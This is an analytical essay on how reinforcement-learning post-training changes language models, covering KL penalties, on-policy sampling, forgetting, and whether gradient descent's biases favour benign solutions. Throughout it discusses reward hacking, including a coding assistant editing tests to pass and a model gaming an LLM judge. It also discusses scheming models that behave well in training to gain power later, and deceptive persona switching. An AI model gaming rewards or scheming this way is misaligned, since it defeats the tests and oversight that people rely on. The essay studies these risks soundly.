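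When scores on their validation problems fell or stopped improving, the researchers made the current policy the new reference and cleared the optimizer's running averages. Each reset relaxed the penalty just when it had begun to hold the policy back. Coding scores had dropped sharply when the researchers extended the first run without a reset, but performance kept improving after they reset it. After eight stages of training, the model had gained about 14% on coding and 55% on logic puzzles.

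Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can also improve the true quality of outputs. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward, and judged the summaries with a larger reward model that stood in for human preferences. A model with 1 billion weights beat the human-written summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference and 78% of the time with a reset every 200 steps. Resets also helped two of the other three models but made almost no difference to the third.

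Lowering β did not work as well as resets, although the formula implies that it should. It gave a similar score on the training reward but a clearly lower one from the judge. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Training in long rounds with a strong penalty seems to settle in regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward, and the learned reward is more accurate there. Resets and a weaker penalty would therefore lead to the same result if every round converged, but real runs can end up elsewhere. On a second dataset, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two.

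### Which recipes still use the penalty

Many published recipes for reasoning models have no such penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and Lambert covers more recent models. The table combines their accounts with those of the papers above.

| Recipe | Penalty for distance from a reference policy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | β = 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps |
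| *Scaling Up RL* | β = 0.0001, with occasional resets |
| Light-R1, Logic-RL | Yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo, Skywork-OR1 | None |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-5 | None |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None |
| TMax | None |

An earlier Kimi method did include a penalty, but in the formula Zhang and colleagues give for it, the penalty depends on distance from the previous policy, so it did not tie the model to its starting point either.

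Developers mostly drop the penalty because it slows learning. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that it kept answers from getting longer, and longer answers often go with better reasoning. The Skywork-OR1 team found in a test that the penalty held the policy so close to the reference that scores on the 2024 AIME stopped improving. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement. Lambert and colleagues left the penalty out of TMax, a recipe for models that work in a computer terminal, after finding that a small one made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

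Lambert argues that the penalty is less necessary when the reward comes from automatic checks, because they are much harder to exploit than learned reward models. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on school mathematics support this. When a fixed rule checked the answers, a model with 0.5 billion weights reached 52% accuracy without a penalty and 44% with one. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the penalty made almost no difference.

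The results were very different when a small language model judged the answers. Without a penalty, the larger model learned to get high scores from the judge while its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty of β = 0.05, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. This is good evidence that the penalty can restrain reward hacking in practice, at a coefficient 50 to 500 times those in the DeepSeek and NVIDIA runs. A method that steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, without penalising distance from the starting model, worked better and reached 67.8%.

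Long tasks with many tool calls have also shifted attention to the mismatch between the policy that generates the answers and the policy being trained. According to Lambert, newer methods limit that gap instead of the distance from the starting model. Dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily make the model drift far, since learning from its own samples may keep the divergence low.

Almost all of this evidence comes from academic work and companies that release their models' weights. Even DeepSeek, which described its method in detail, did not release its training data or full configurations, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish most of these settings, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether a given frontier model was trained with a penalty, how large β was, or how often the reference model changed.

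## How learning from the model's own samples limits change

Many developers of reasoning models no longer penalise distance from the starting model, yet reinforcement learning still tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. The best-supported explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it produced itself, so training mostly shifts probability among things the model already does. This is optimists' strongest empirical argument. Unlike a trust region, the effect can last for a whole run.

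### Why identical rewards teach nothing

For a single prompt, policy-gradient methods follow the slope

∇V = E[(r − V) ∇log π(y)],

where y is an answer sampled from the policy, r is its reward, and V is the average reward. Answers that beat the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, r − V is always zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

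*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) works this out for GRPO, which divides r − V by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers. If all 16 answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero. If one succeeds, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. GRPO therefore gives a rare success extra weight, but it has no reward signal to learn from until the model produces one.

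Drawing more samples does not fully solve the problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that even the exact gradient, averaged over all possible answers, is small when rewards vary little:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the probability of success is p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so the factor σ^(2/3) is 0.63 when p is 50% and 0.001 when p is one in a billion. The true slope can fall much faster than this bound as p shrinks. For example, if a policy had a separate score for each answer and only one answer were correct, raising that answer's score would increase its probability at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.0001 when p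 is one in 10,000.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect on seven text-generation tasks with GPT-2 and T5, two small, older models. On three of the tasks, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied. On two of these three, the correlation between a prompt's initial variation in reward and how much its reward later changed was 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised fine-tuning. The Adam optimizer did not fix this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's gradient. A little supervised fine-tuning beforehand did help. On some tasks, fine-tuning on example answers for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Developers can therefore remove this limit with a little supervised fine-tuning, even unintentionally.

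### How rare is too rare

Suppose each update uses 8,192 sampled answers, and the probability of some behaviour stays fixed.

| Probability per answer | Expected appearances per update | Chance of appearing within 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.82 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0082 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000082 | 8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000082 | 0.8% |

A reward can quickly begin to reinforce the first behaviour, but it will probably never act on the last one directly.

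However, this probability can change during training. Suppose a coding assistant could pass a test by rewriting the expected result, but would first have to open the test file. It opens the file in one task out of 10,000 and rewrites the result in one out of 100,000 of those cases, so the full behaviour has a probability of one in a billion. Opening the file also helps with genuine repairs, because it shows what the program should do. If training raises the rate of opening the file to 50%, the full behaviour becomes 5,000 times as likely before any example of it has been rewarded. Its probability is then one in 200,000, and it appears about once every 24 updates.

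On-policy sampling limits which answers the reward can act on directly, but updates also change the probability of answers the model did not sample, because all answers depend on the same weights. Emergent misalignment shows that such side effects can extend far beyond the training examples, although those experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation, with no credit for coming close, and varied how likely the models were to produce it before training.

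| Model | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |

These models differ in more than their starting rates, but changing the starting rate within one model had the same effect. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to produce the quotation 43% of the time, reinforcement learning raised the rate to 100%. After they trained each of the four models to avoid the quotation, the rate stayed at zero during reinforcement learning.

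Partial credit for near matches raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to almost 50%. On one problem from the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 4% to 10% correct when only the final answer counted, and to 92% when it also earned credit for intermediate results. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows. Their results support a more modest claim, because both models already succeeded occasionally before this training. A model they had trained to avoid the correct AIME answer still never gave it, although its average reward rose to about 0.6, apparently because it learned some of the intermediate steps.

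### RL's Razor

Most tasks have many good solutions, and on-policy training seems to favour those closest to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by teaching models new tasks and measuring what they forgot. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, trying a range of settings for both. The fine-tuning answers for mathematics and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

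The researchers then retested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Among models about equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their old abilities, while fine-tuned models lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to learn what predicts forgetting, but this required far more training runs than were practical with language models. They instead trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

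The best predictor was the KL divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the *new* task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. A single curve fitted both training methods, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker but still substantial, with an R² of 0.71.

Further tests pointed to the training data as the cause of the difference in forgetting. The researchers calculated which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. Training on other models' good and bad answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Learning from the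 model's own samples protected old abilities, and penalising wrong answers made little difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. As before, with a reward of 0 or 1, the closest policy that always succeeds keeps the starting model's successful answers in their original proportions. They treat training as a cycle of selecting the successful answers, fitting the policy to them, and sampling again. They prove that this cycle converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) that the model can represent.

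The proof treats a whole answer as one action and assumes that the model can represent at least one policy that always succeeds. It also assumes that the policies the model can represent form an exponential family, a condition that neural networks generally do not meet, as the paper acknowledges. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

The experiments are better evidence for the effect than the proof is. Ordinary training takes only one or a few gradient steps before sampling again, which can lead to a policy other than the closest one. Suppose a policy has a separate score for each answer, and two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%. The gradient raises the first score three times as fast, so the ratio between the two probabilities grows, whereas the closest policy would keep it at three to one. The theorem also measures closeness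 by KL(π ‖ π₀), while KL(π₀ ‖ π) predicted forgetting best, although the two were almost equally good in the digit experiment (R² of 0.93 and 0.96).

### A few decisive tokens

*Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning changed a model's next-token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, even when the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Its token-swapping experiments also showed that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on a small share of tokens. The base model answered about 8% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer (less than 4%) with the trained model's choices raised this to 25%, the trained model's level. Putting the base model's choices into the trained model's answers erased the gain after about 29 replacements per answer.

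A training recipe with looser limits produced a bigger improvement, and the base model needed about 280 token replacements per answer to go from 8% to 44%. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable, so a person checking the text might not notice which choices made the difference.

Sometimes the first two tokens of an answer account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. When they ran reinforcement learning themselves, the probability of this opening rose from 14% to 65%. If all other openings are grouped together, this change is a divergence of only 0.68 nats.

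The opening of an answer also affected safety. The same base model tended to refuse both harmful and harmless requests after "I'm sorry", and gave more harmful answers after "Okay" and a comma. A reward that favoured one opening for unrelated reasons could therefore change how often a model refuses while barely changing its probabilities at later positions.

### Whether training exceeds the starting model

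If reinforcement learning only redistributes probability, a trained model should not solve problems that its starting model could never solve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of counting as solved at k = 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on mathematics, coding and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. The table shows results for a 7-billion-weight model on the problems it was trained on.

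| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19 problems at least once, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Lucky guesses could inflate math scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution to most of them. Coding tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Adding a small KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not preserve the base model's breadth, since it left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128.

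NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), which used long training runs with reference resets, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports many tasks that the starting model never solved, however many samples the researchers drew, but that the trained model solved every time. The paper attributes this to longer training and to tasks that were new to the model.

Later evidence supports parts of both views. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that after reinforcement learning, the questions models had stopped solving outnumbered those they had started solving. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports sudden jumps from complete failure to mastery on hard families of tasks when training began with partial credit and later rewarded only full success. It also found that reinforcement learning mainly sharpened existing skills on easier tasks or with weaker training set-ups.

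Cai and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a staged curriculum on five models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. But each of the curriculum's three rounds included supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems, so the gain did not come from the models' own samples alone.

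Part of the disagreement comes from treating pass@256 as a sharp boundary. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and a long training run would easily sample and reinforce those successes. The kind of task also matters, because pretraining covers a great deal of school and competition mathematics, so reinforcement learning has fewer new solutions to discover there than in unfamiliar puzzles.

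The outcome of this dispute has limited importance for safety. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the starting model limits which answers are possible, not how common they become. Their table shows success on a single attempt rising more than fourfold. A reward that favours a harmful behaviour could likewise make it routine, even if the starting model produces it only once in 256 answers.

### Several tasks in a row

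RL's Razor concerns one new task at a time, but developers often train a model on many. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model that handles images and text on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They measured its accuracy on each task just after training on it and again at the end of the sequence.

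| Method | Average just after each task | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they still lost between 6 and 14 percentage points. Training also weakened abilities the model had before the sequence. On 11 other benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 53.1% after GRPO without the penalty, 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

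Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty measures divergence on the wrong prompts, because it compares policies on the current task, while forgetting depends on how the policy has changed on earlier tasks. Across three model sizes, the penalty consistently slowed learning without reliably improving final accuracy. A method that discouraged further changes to the weights that had moved most in earlier tasks ended at 67.3% accuracy, only 2.4 points below its average accuracy measured just after training on each task.

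These results do not contradict RL's Razor, because each task starts from the policy the previous task produced, so the changes can add up.

### Near and nearest

On-policy training favours the full-reward solution nearest to the starting model, but that solution can still be far away if the starting model rarely succeeds. Optimists can reasonably expect training to leave much of the behaviour that does not affect the reward unchanged, and to arrive at a familiar solution rather than a strange one that scores equally well. They have less reason to expect the familiar solution when the strange one scores better.

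The coding assistant edits 1% of failing tests, and its repairs pass 60% of the time. If training can teach the assistant to produce only repairs that pass, the nearest policy with full reward edits the test 1.7% of the time, at a divergence of 0.5 nats. If it cannot learn which repairs will pass, the only policy with full reward edits the test every time, at a divergence of 4.6 nats.

Sampling would not prevent the second outcome, because the first batch of 8,192 answers would already contain about 82 edited tests. Each update that made editing more common would put more edited tests into the next batch, and on-policy learning alone would not return the assistant to its starting behaviour.

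## Whether gradient descent's inductive biases favour benign solutions

Many policies can earn the same reward in training and behave differently afterwards. A coding assistant that passes every test may have learned to write working software, to satisfy tests by any means, or to behave well until some condition changes. On-policy training favours policies close to the starting model, but several policies that earn the same reward may be about equally close. Some optimists argue that gradient descent tends to find a benign one. Their arguments are about which solution training reaches, not how far it is from the starting model, so they could hold even if training changed the model a great deal.

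### Counting the models that fit

Much of this debate is about scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a "counting argument" for expecting it. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a very wide range of long-term goals could give a schemer reason to behave well during training. So more kinds of schemer than non-schemer earn high reward. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

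Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. One of their examples is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible questions. There are 19,999 possible answers, and a function that fits the 992 training questions can give any of them to the other questions. If training picked at random from all such functions, the network would get about one new question in 20,000 right, but real networks learn to add numbers they have not seen. Wider networks, which can express more functions, also usually generalise better, although the counting argument implies they should do worse.

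Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise poorly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of test examples right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope add that the poisoned networks were usually close to the good ones in their weights, though their plot reduces the weights to two dimensions, which can distort distances. The experiment also shows that generalisation depends heavily on the objective, since one extra term was enough to make training produce networks that fail on test examples.

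Belrose and Pope conclude from this that we cannot treat all the models that fit the training data as equally likely. They think this removes most of the reason to expect scheming, and they put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Training does not draw at random from all possible functions, but a counting argument can still favour some functions over others by counting the weight settings that produce each one. Suppose a network has 30 weights, each either 0 or 1. One simple function depends on only 10 of them, so the other 20 can take any values, and 2²⁰ settings (about a million) produce it. A more complicated function depends on 20 weights, which leaves 2¹⁰ settings, or 1,024. If 100 such complicated functions also fit the training data, a random draw from all the settings that fit gives the simple function 91% of the time, but if a million fit, that falls to 0.1%.

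Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's post. Counting solutions and favouring simple ones amount to the same calculation, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It could still predict scheming if enough long-term goals fit the training data and few of them are much more complicated than the intended goal. Neither side measures those weights for a language model's goals, so the 0.1% figure has little more support than the claim that training would usually produce schemers.

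Belrose and Pope also argue that the biases of real networks work against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, and a long chain of if-then reasoning is hard to fit into a few layers. In a network of 40 layers, a computation that needs 20 consecutive layers can start in 21 places, while one that needs all 40 can start in only one. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when a subtle cue suggests that it could misbehave without being caught.

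These biases probably make scheming harder to learn, but neither rules it out. A reasoning model can write out a long chain of thought, so the number of layers doesn't limit how many steps it can take. Ordinary safety training already teaches sharp changes in behaviour, since changing one word can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise grant.

### Gradient descent or the network

Belrose and Pope give gradient descent much of the credit for avoiding bad solutions, but some of that credit may belong to the networks themselves. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained small networks without gradients. One method guessed complete sets of weights at random until it found a set that classified every training example correctly. These networks did about as well on new examples as those trained by SGD. Random guessing follows no path and has no preference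 for nearby weights, so the locality of updates can't explain its success. In terms of the 30-weight network above, functions that generalise well may occupy more of the weight space.

Chiang and colleagues could test this only with very few training examples. If a random network has an independent 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, about one network in a million will fit 20 examples, and about one in 10³⁰ will fit 100.

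Later studies attribute more of some networks' generalisation to gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random and trained networks that fitted small datasets perfectly. Widening the networks improved generalisation, which they attribute to SGD. Adding depth worsened generalisation similarly in random and trained networks, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, which theorists often use as a simplified stand-in for a full network. They proved that random guessing generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

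The two studies disagree about the effect of depth, but both suggest that gradient descent matters more in wide networks, and language models are very wide. Neither study tested a pretrained language model. The closest evidence for those models comes from *Neural Thickets*, where random search rivalled reinforcement learning, but only when it started from pretrained weights. This fits the view that the starting model matters more than the search method.

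In an earlier experiment, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, 2020) gave gradient descent a bad starting point by first training image classifiers on random labels, which the networks could only memorise. They then trained the same networks on the correct labels. SGD again fitted the training data, but the networks generalised poorly. When the researchers added explicit regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions whether or not they fit the data, the bad start did no harm.

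Without other pressure, gradient descent can settle on a poor solution near its starting point even when much better ones exist. Pretraining on human text gives a far better starting point than memorising noise does. But if the starting model has a bad tendency that doesn't stop it from fitting the new data, the same locality could preserve that tendency.

### Whether schemers are simpler

Even if training favours simple solutions, this may not make scheming less likely. Carlsmith points out that "simple" can refer to the length of the shortest program that does what the network does, or to the number of parameters the network uses to do it. Some writers call a hypothesis simple just because it is likely, which makes it true by definition that simple hypotheses are likely. Carlsmith mostly uses the number of parameters, because an algorithm that needs fewer of them leaves more for other work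 that raises the reward.

A schemer has an advantage because many different goals could lead a model to scheme. Training could produce whichever long-term goal is easiest to encode, whereas a model that is honestly helpful needs a goal like honesty or helpfulness, which may be complicated. Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model.

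The real saving should be much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to do well in training. Once the concept exists, training only needs to connect it to the part of the network that drives behaviour. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become a goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Scheming may also need extra parameters for working out when to behave well and when to defect. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but the difference may be very small.

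A small share of a model's capacity could still make a large difference to the probability that training finds a solution. If each extra bit halves that probability, 50 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith notes that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger has analysed scheming on the assumption that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but Carlsmith does not take this for granted. The dispute therefore depends more on how strongly gradient descent favours slightly simpler models than on how many parameters a goal takes.

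Very strict selection for simple goals leads to strange predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins in a game should end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks a model's goals would more naturally involve things that mattered during training. But the intended goal matters during training too, so a preference for familiar concepts would favour honest models as well as schemers.

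### Removing a hidden plan

*AI is easy to control* (Pope and Belrose, 2023) argues that a model's secret plan to kill the user would not survive training. Because gradient descent adjusts every weight, the argument goes, it could dismantle the circuits behind the plan and turn them into circuits that improve performance directly. Byrnes (2023) quotes this passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

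This is a good argument when the plan is active during ordinary tasks. A model that uses part of its computation for plotting has less left for the task, and gradient descent will usually shift that computation to the task. The argument is much weaker for circuits that switch on only in situations that don't occur in training. If a circuit has no effect on any training example, small changes to it don't change the reward, so its gradient is zero.

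Updates for other purposes could still damage such a circuit by accident, because most weights serve several functions. Weight decay, which many developers use, could also damage it by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With a decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001, which is usual in reinforcement learning, an unused weight shrinks by one ten-millionth of its size per step, or 0.1% over 10,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, which is closer to pretraining, it would shrink by about 95% over 100,000 steps. Weight decay may therefore remove unused circuits in pretraining, but it has very little effect on them in a typical reinforcement-learning run.

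Byrnes replies that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, but he suggests this is because the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent. His main objection is that the essay depends on future AI being trained much like current language models, while he expects the most powerful systems to learn more like brains. For systems like current language models, he finds many of the essay's claims and some of the pessimists' claims plausible.

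Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes another of the essay's arguments, that human values are easy to learn. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, answers that a capable AI will of course be able to work out what people want, but this does not mean it will care. He expects its motives to match people's wishes in the narrow conditions of training and to diverge from them as its abilities and circumstances change.

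In a comment on the same page, Pope replies that the essay was about motives as well as knowledge. He thinks training can easily connect human values to decision-making, so a model would acquire those values well before it could destroy civilisation.

Pope's answer meets the objection in principle, but whether it works in practice depends on what training rewards. After pretraining, a coding assistant can represent both "what the user wants" and "what will pass the tests". If both concepts are equally easy to use, the first gains no advantage from having been easy to learn. When the two lead to different actions and the reward depends on the tests, training strengthens the second.

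### Refining what the model already does

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) asks whether policy-gradient methods such as PPO produce "reward optimizers", agents that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. Suppose a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to this action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the reward, there is no reward-seeking computation to strengthen. Turner therefore expects training to build on what a network already does, much as an animal that runs from wolves can easily learn to run from bears.

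Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. We can't infer from the reward alone which one the robot will pursue.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that a system that understands the world well should tend to score higher by choosing actions because they will earn reward than by trying to complete the task. He granted that gradient descent can miss the best solution, but still regarded a lower loss as a strong reason to expect one model over another. He suggested that Turner's reasoning would make it surprising that GPT-3 ever learned what words mean, since it must have begun with mere statistical associations between them.

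This advantage takes effect faster when the two strategies earn different rewards more often. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.01 more per task on average, starts with a probability of 0.1%, and its odds grow by a factor of e^0.01 at each update. It would reach 50% after about 690 updates. With an advantage of 0.0001, it would take about 69,000.

Lukas Finnveden argued that a policy aimed at the task might survive if reward and the task differed only in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of its own reward. But if they differ slightly all the time, as they do when people rate answers, he said, reward-seeking would almost always earn slightly more. Byrnes answered that other pressures, such as regularisation, could still favour a policy that earns slightly less. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports a broader objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who holds that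 reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for a robot that learns from scratch. Pretraining text is full of descriptions of rewards, tests and graders, so a language model can reason about them from the first step of reinforcement learning. Turner accepted this in a note added to the essay in 2025, writing that training on human feedback may well reinforce such reasoning.

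Even where Turner is right, the argument rules out only one kind of bad outcome. An assistant can edit tests out of habit without thinking about reward. If editing them brings more reward, updates will strengthen the habit just as they strengthen the robot's reach for the rubbish.

### Reusing human characters

The most specific account of what training reuses is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic. According to the paper, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text means predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a training example changes the model by providing evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

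This offers an explanation for emergent misalignment. An assistant that slips security flaws into code without telling anyone is more likely to be malicious than one that doesn't, so training on such code strengthens malicious characters. It also explains why models did not become broadly misaligned when researchers trained them on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it, since a helpful assistant would write insecure code on request.

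Some of the evidence comes from studying features, which are patterns in a network's activity that tend to respond to one concept. Marks and colleagues report that features identified before post-training usually still work afterwards. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. In GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In other models, a direction of activity that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

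The models' behaviour also shows traces of the training text. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing its secret goal, the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. Stories about AI takeover often use this example, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged such a goal.

They suggest that gradient descent has an inductive bias towards such reuse, because pretraining has already produced machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and adapting it is easier than building something new. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones in many animals instead of developing new ones each time. Post-training tasks also suit the existing machinery, because developers mostly reward conversation that a knowledgeable and ethical person could produce.

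This is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be missing what post-training adds. The theory is also flexible, because several characters might write the same bad code. This helps it fit the finding by Li, Dai and colleagues that training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice move a model in almost unrelated directions, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

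Some results suggest that post-training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one it dislikes, and had it continue the user's text. In one version, it assigned 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The pretrained model usually gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text written in the user's voice. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that the Assistant's traits might leak into other characters or that the underlying model might have acquired preferences of its own.

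Harmful behaviour could also arise without a harmful character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know about them and Alice never answers, but the system as a whole deceives the user. Checking only whether the characters are honest would miss the mechanism that chooses between them.

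Marks and colleagues expect part of their case to weaken as post-training grows. If post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, little besides personas can develop. They think post-training can probably teach new abilities too, and that far more of it would create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. The evidence so far on whether it can teach new abilities is mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

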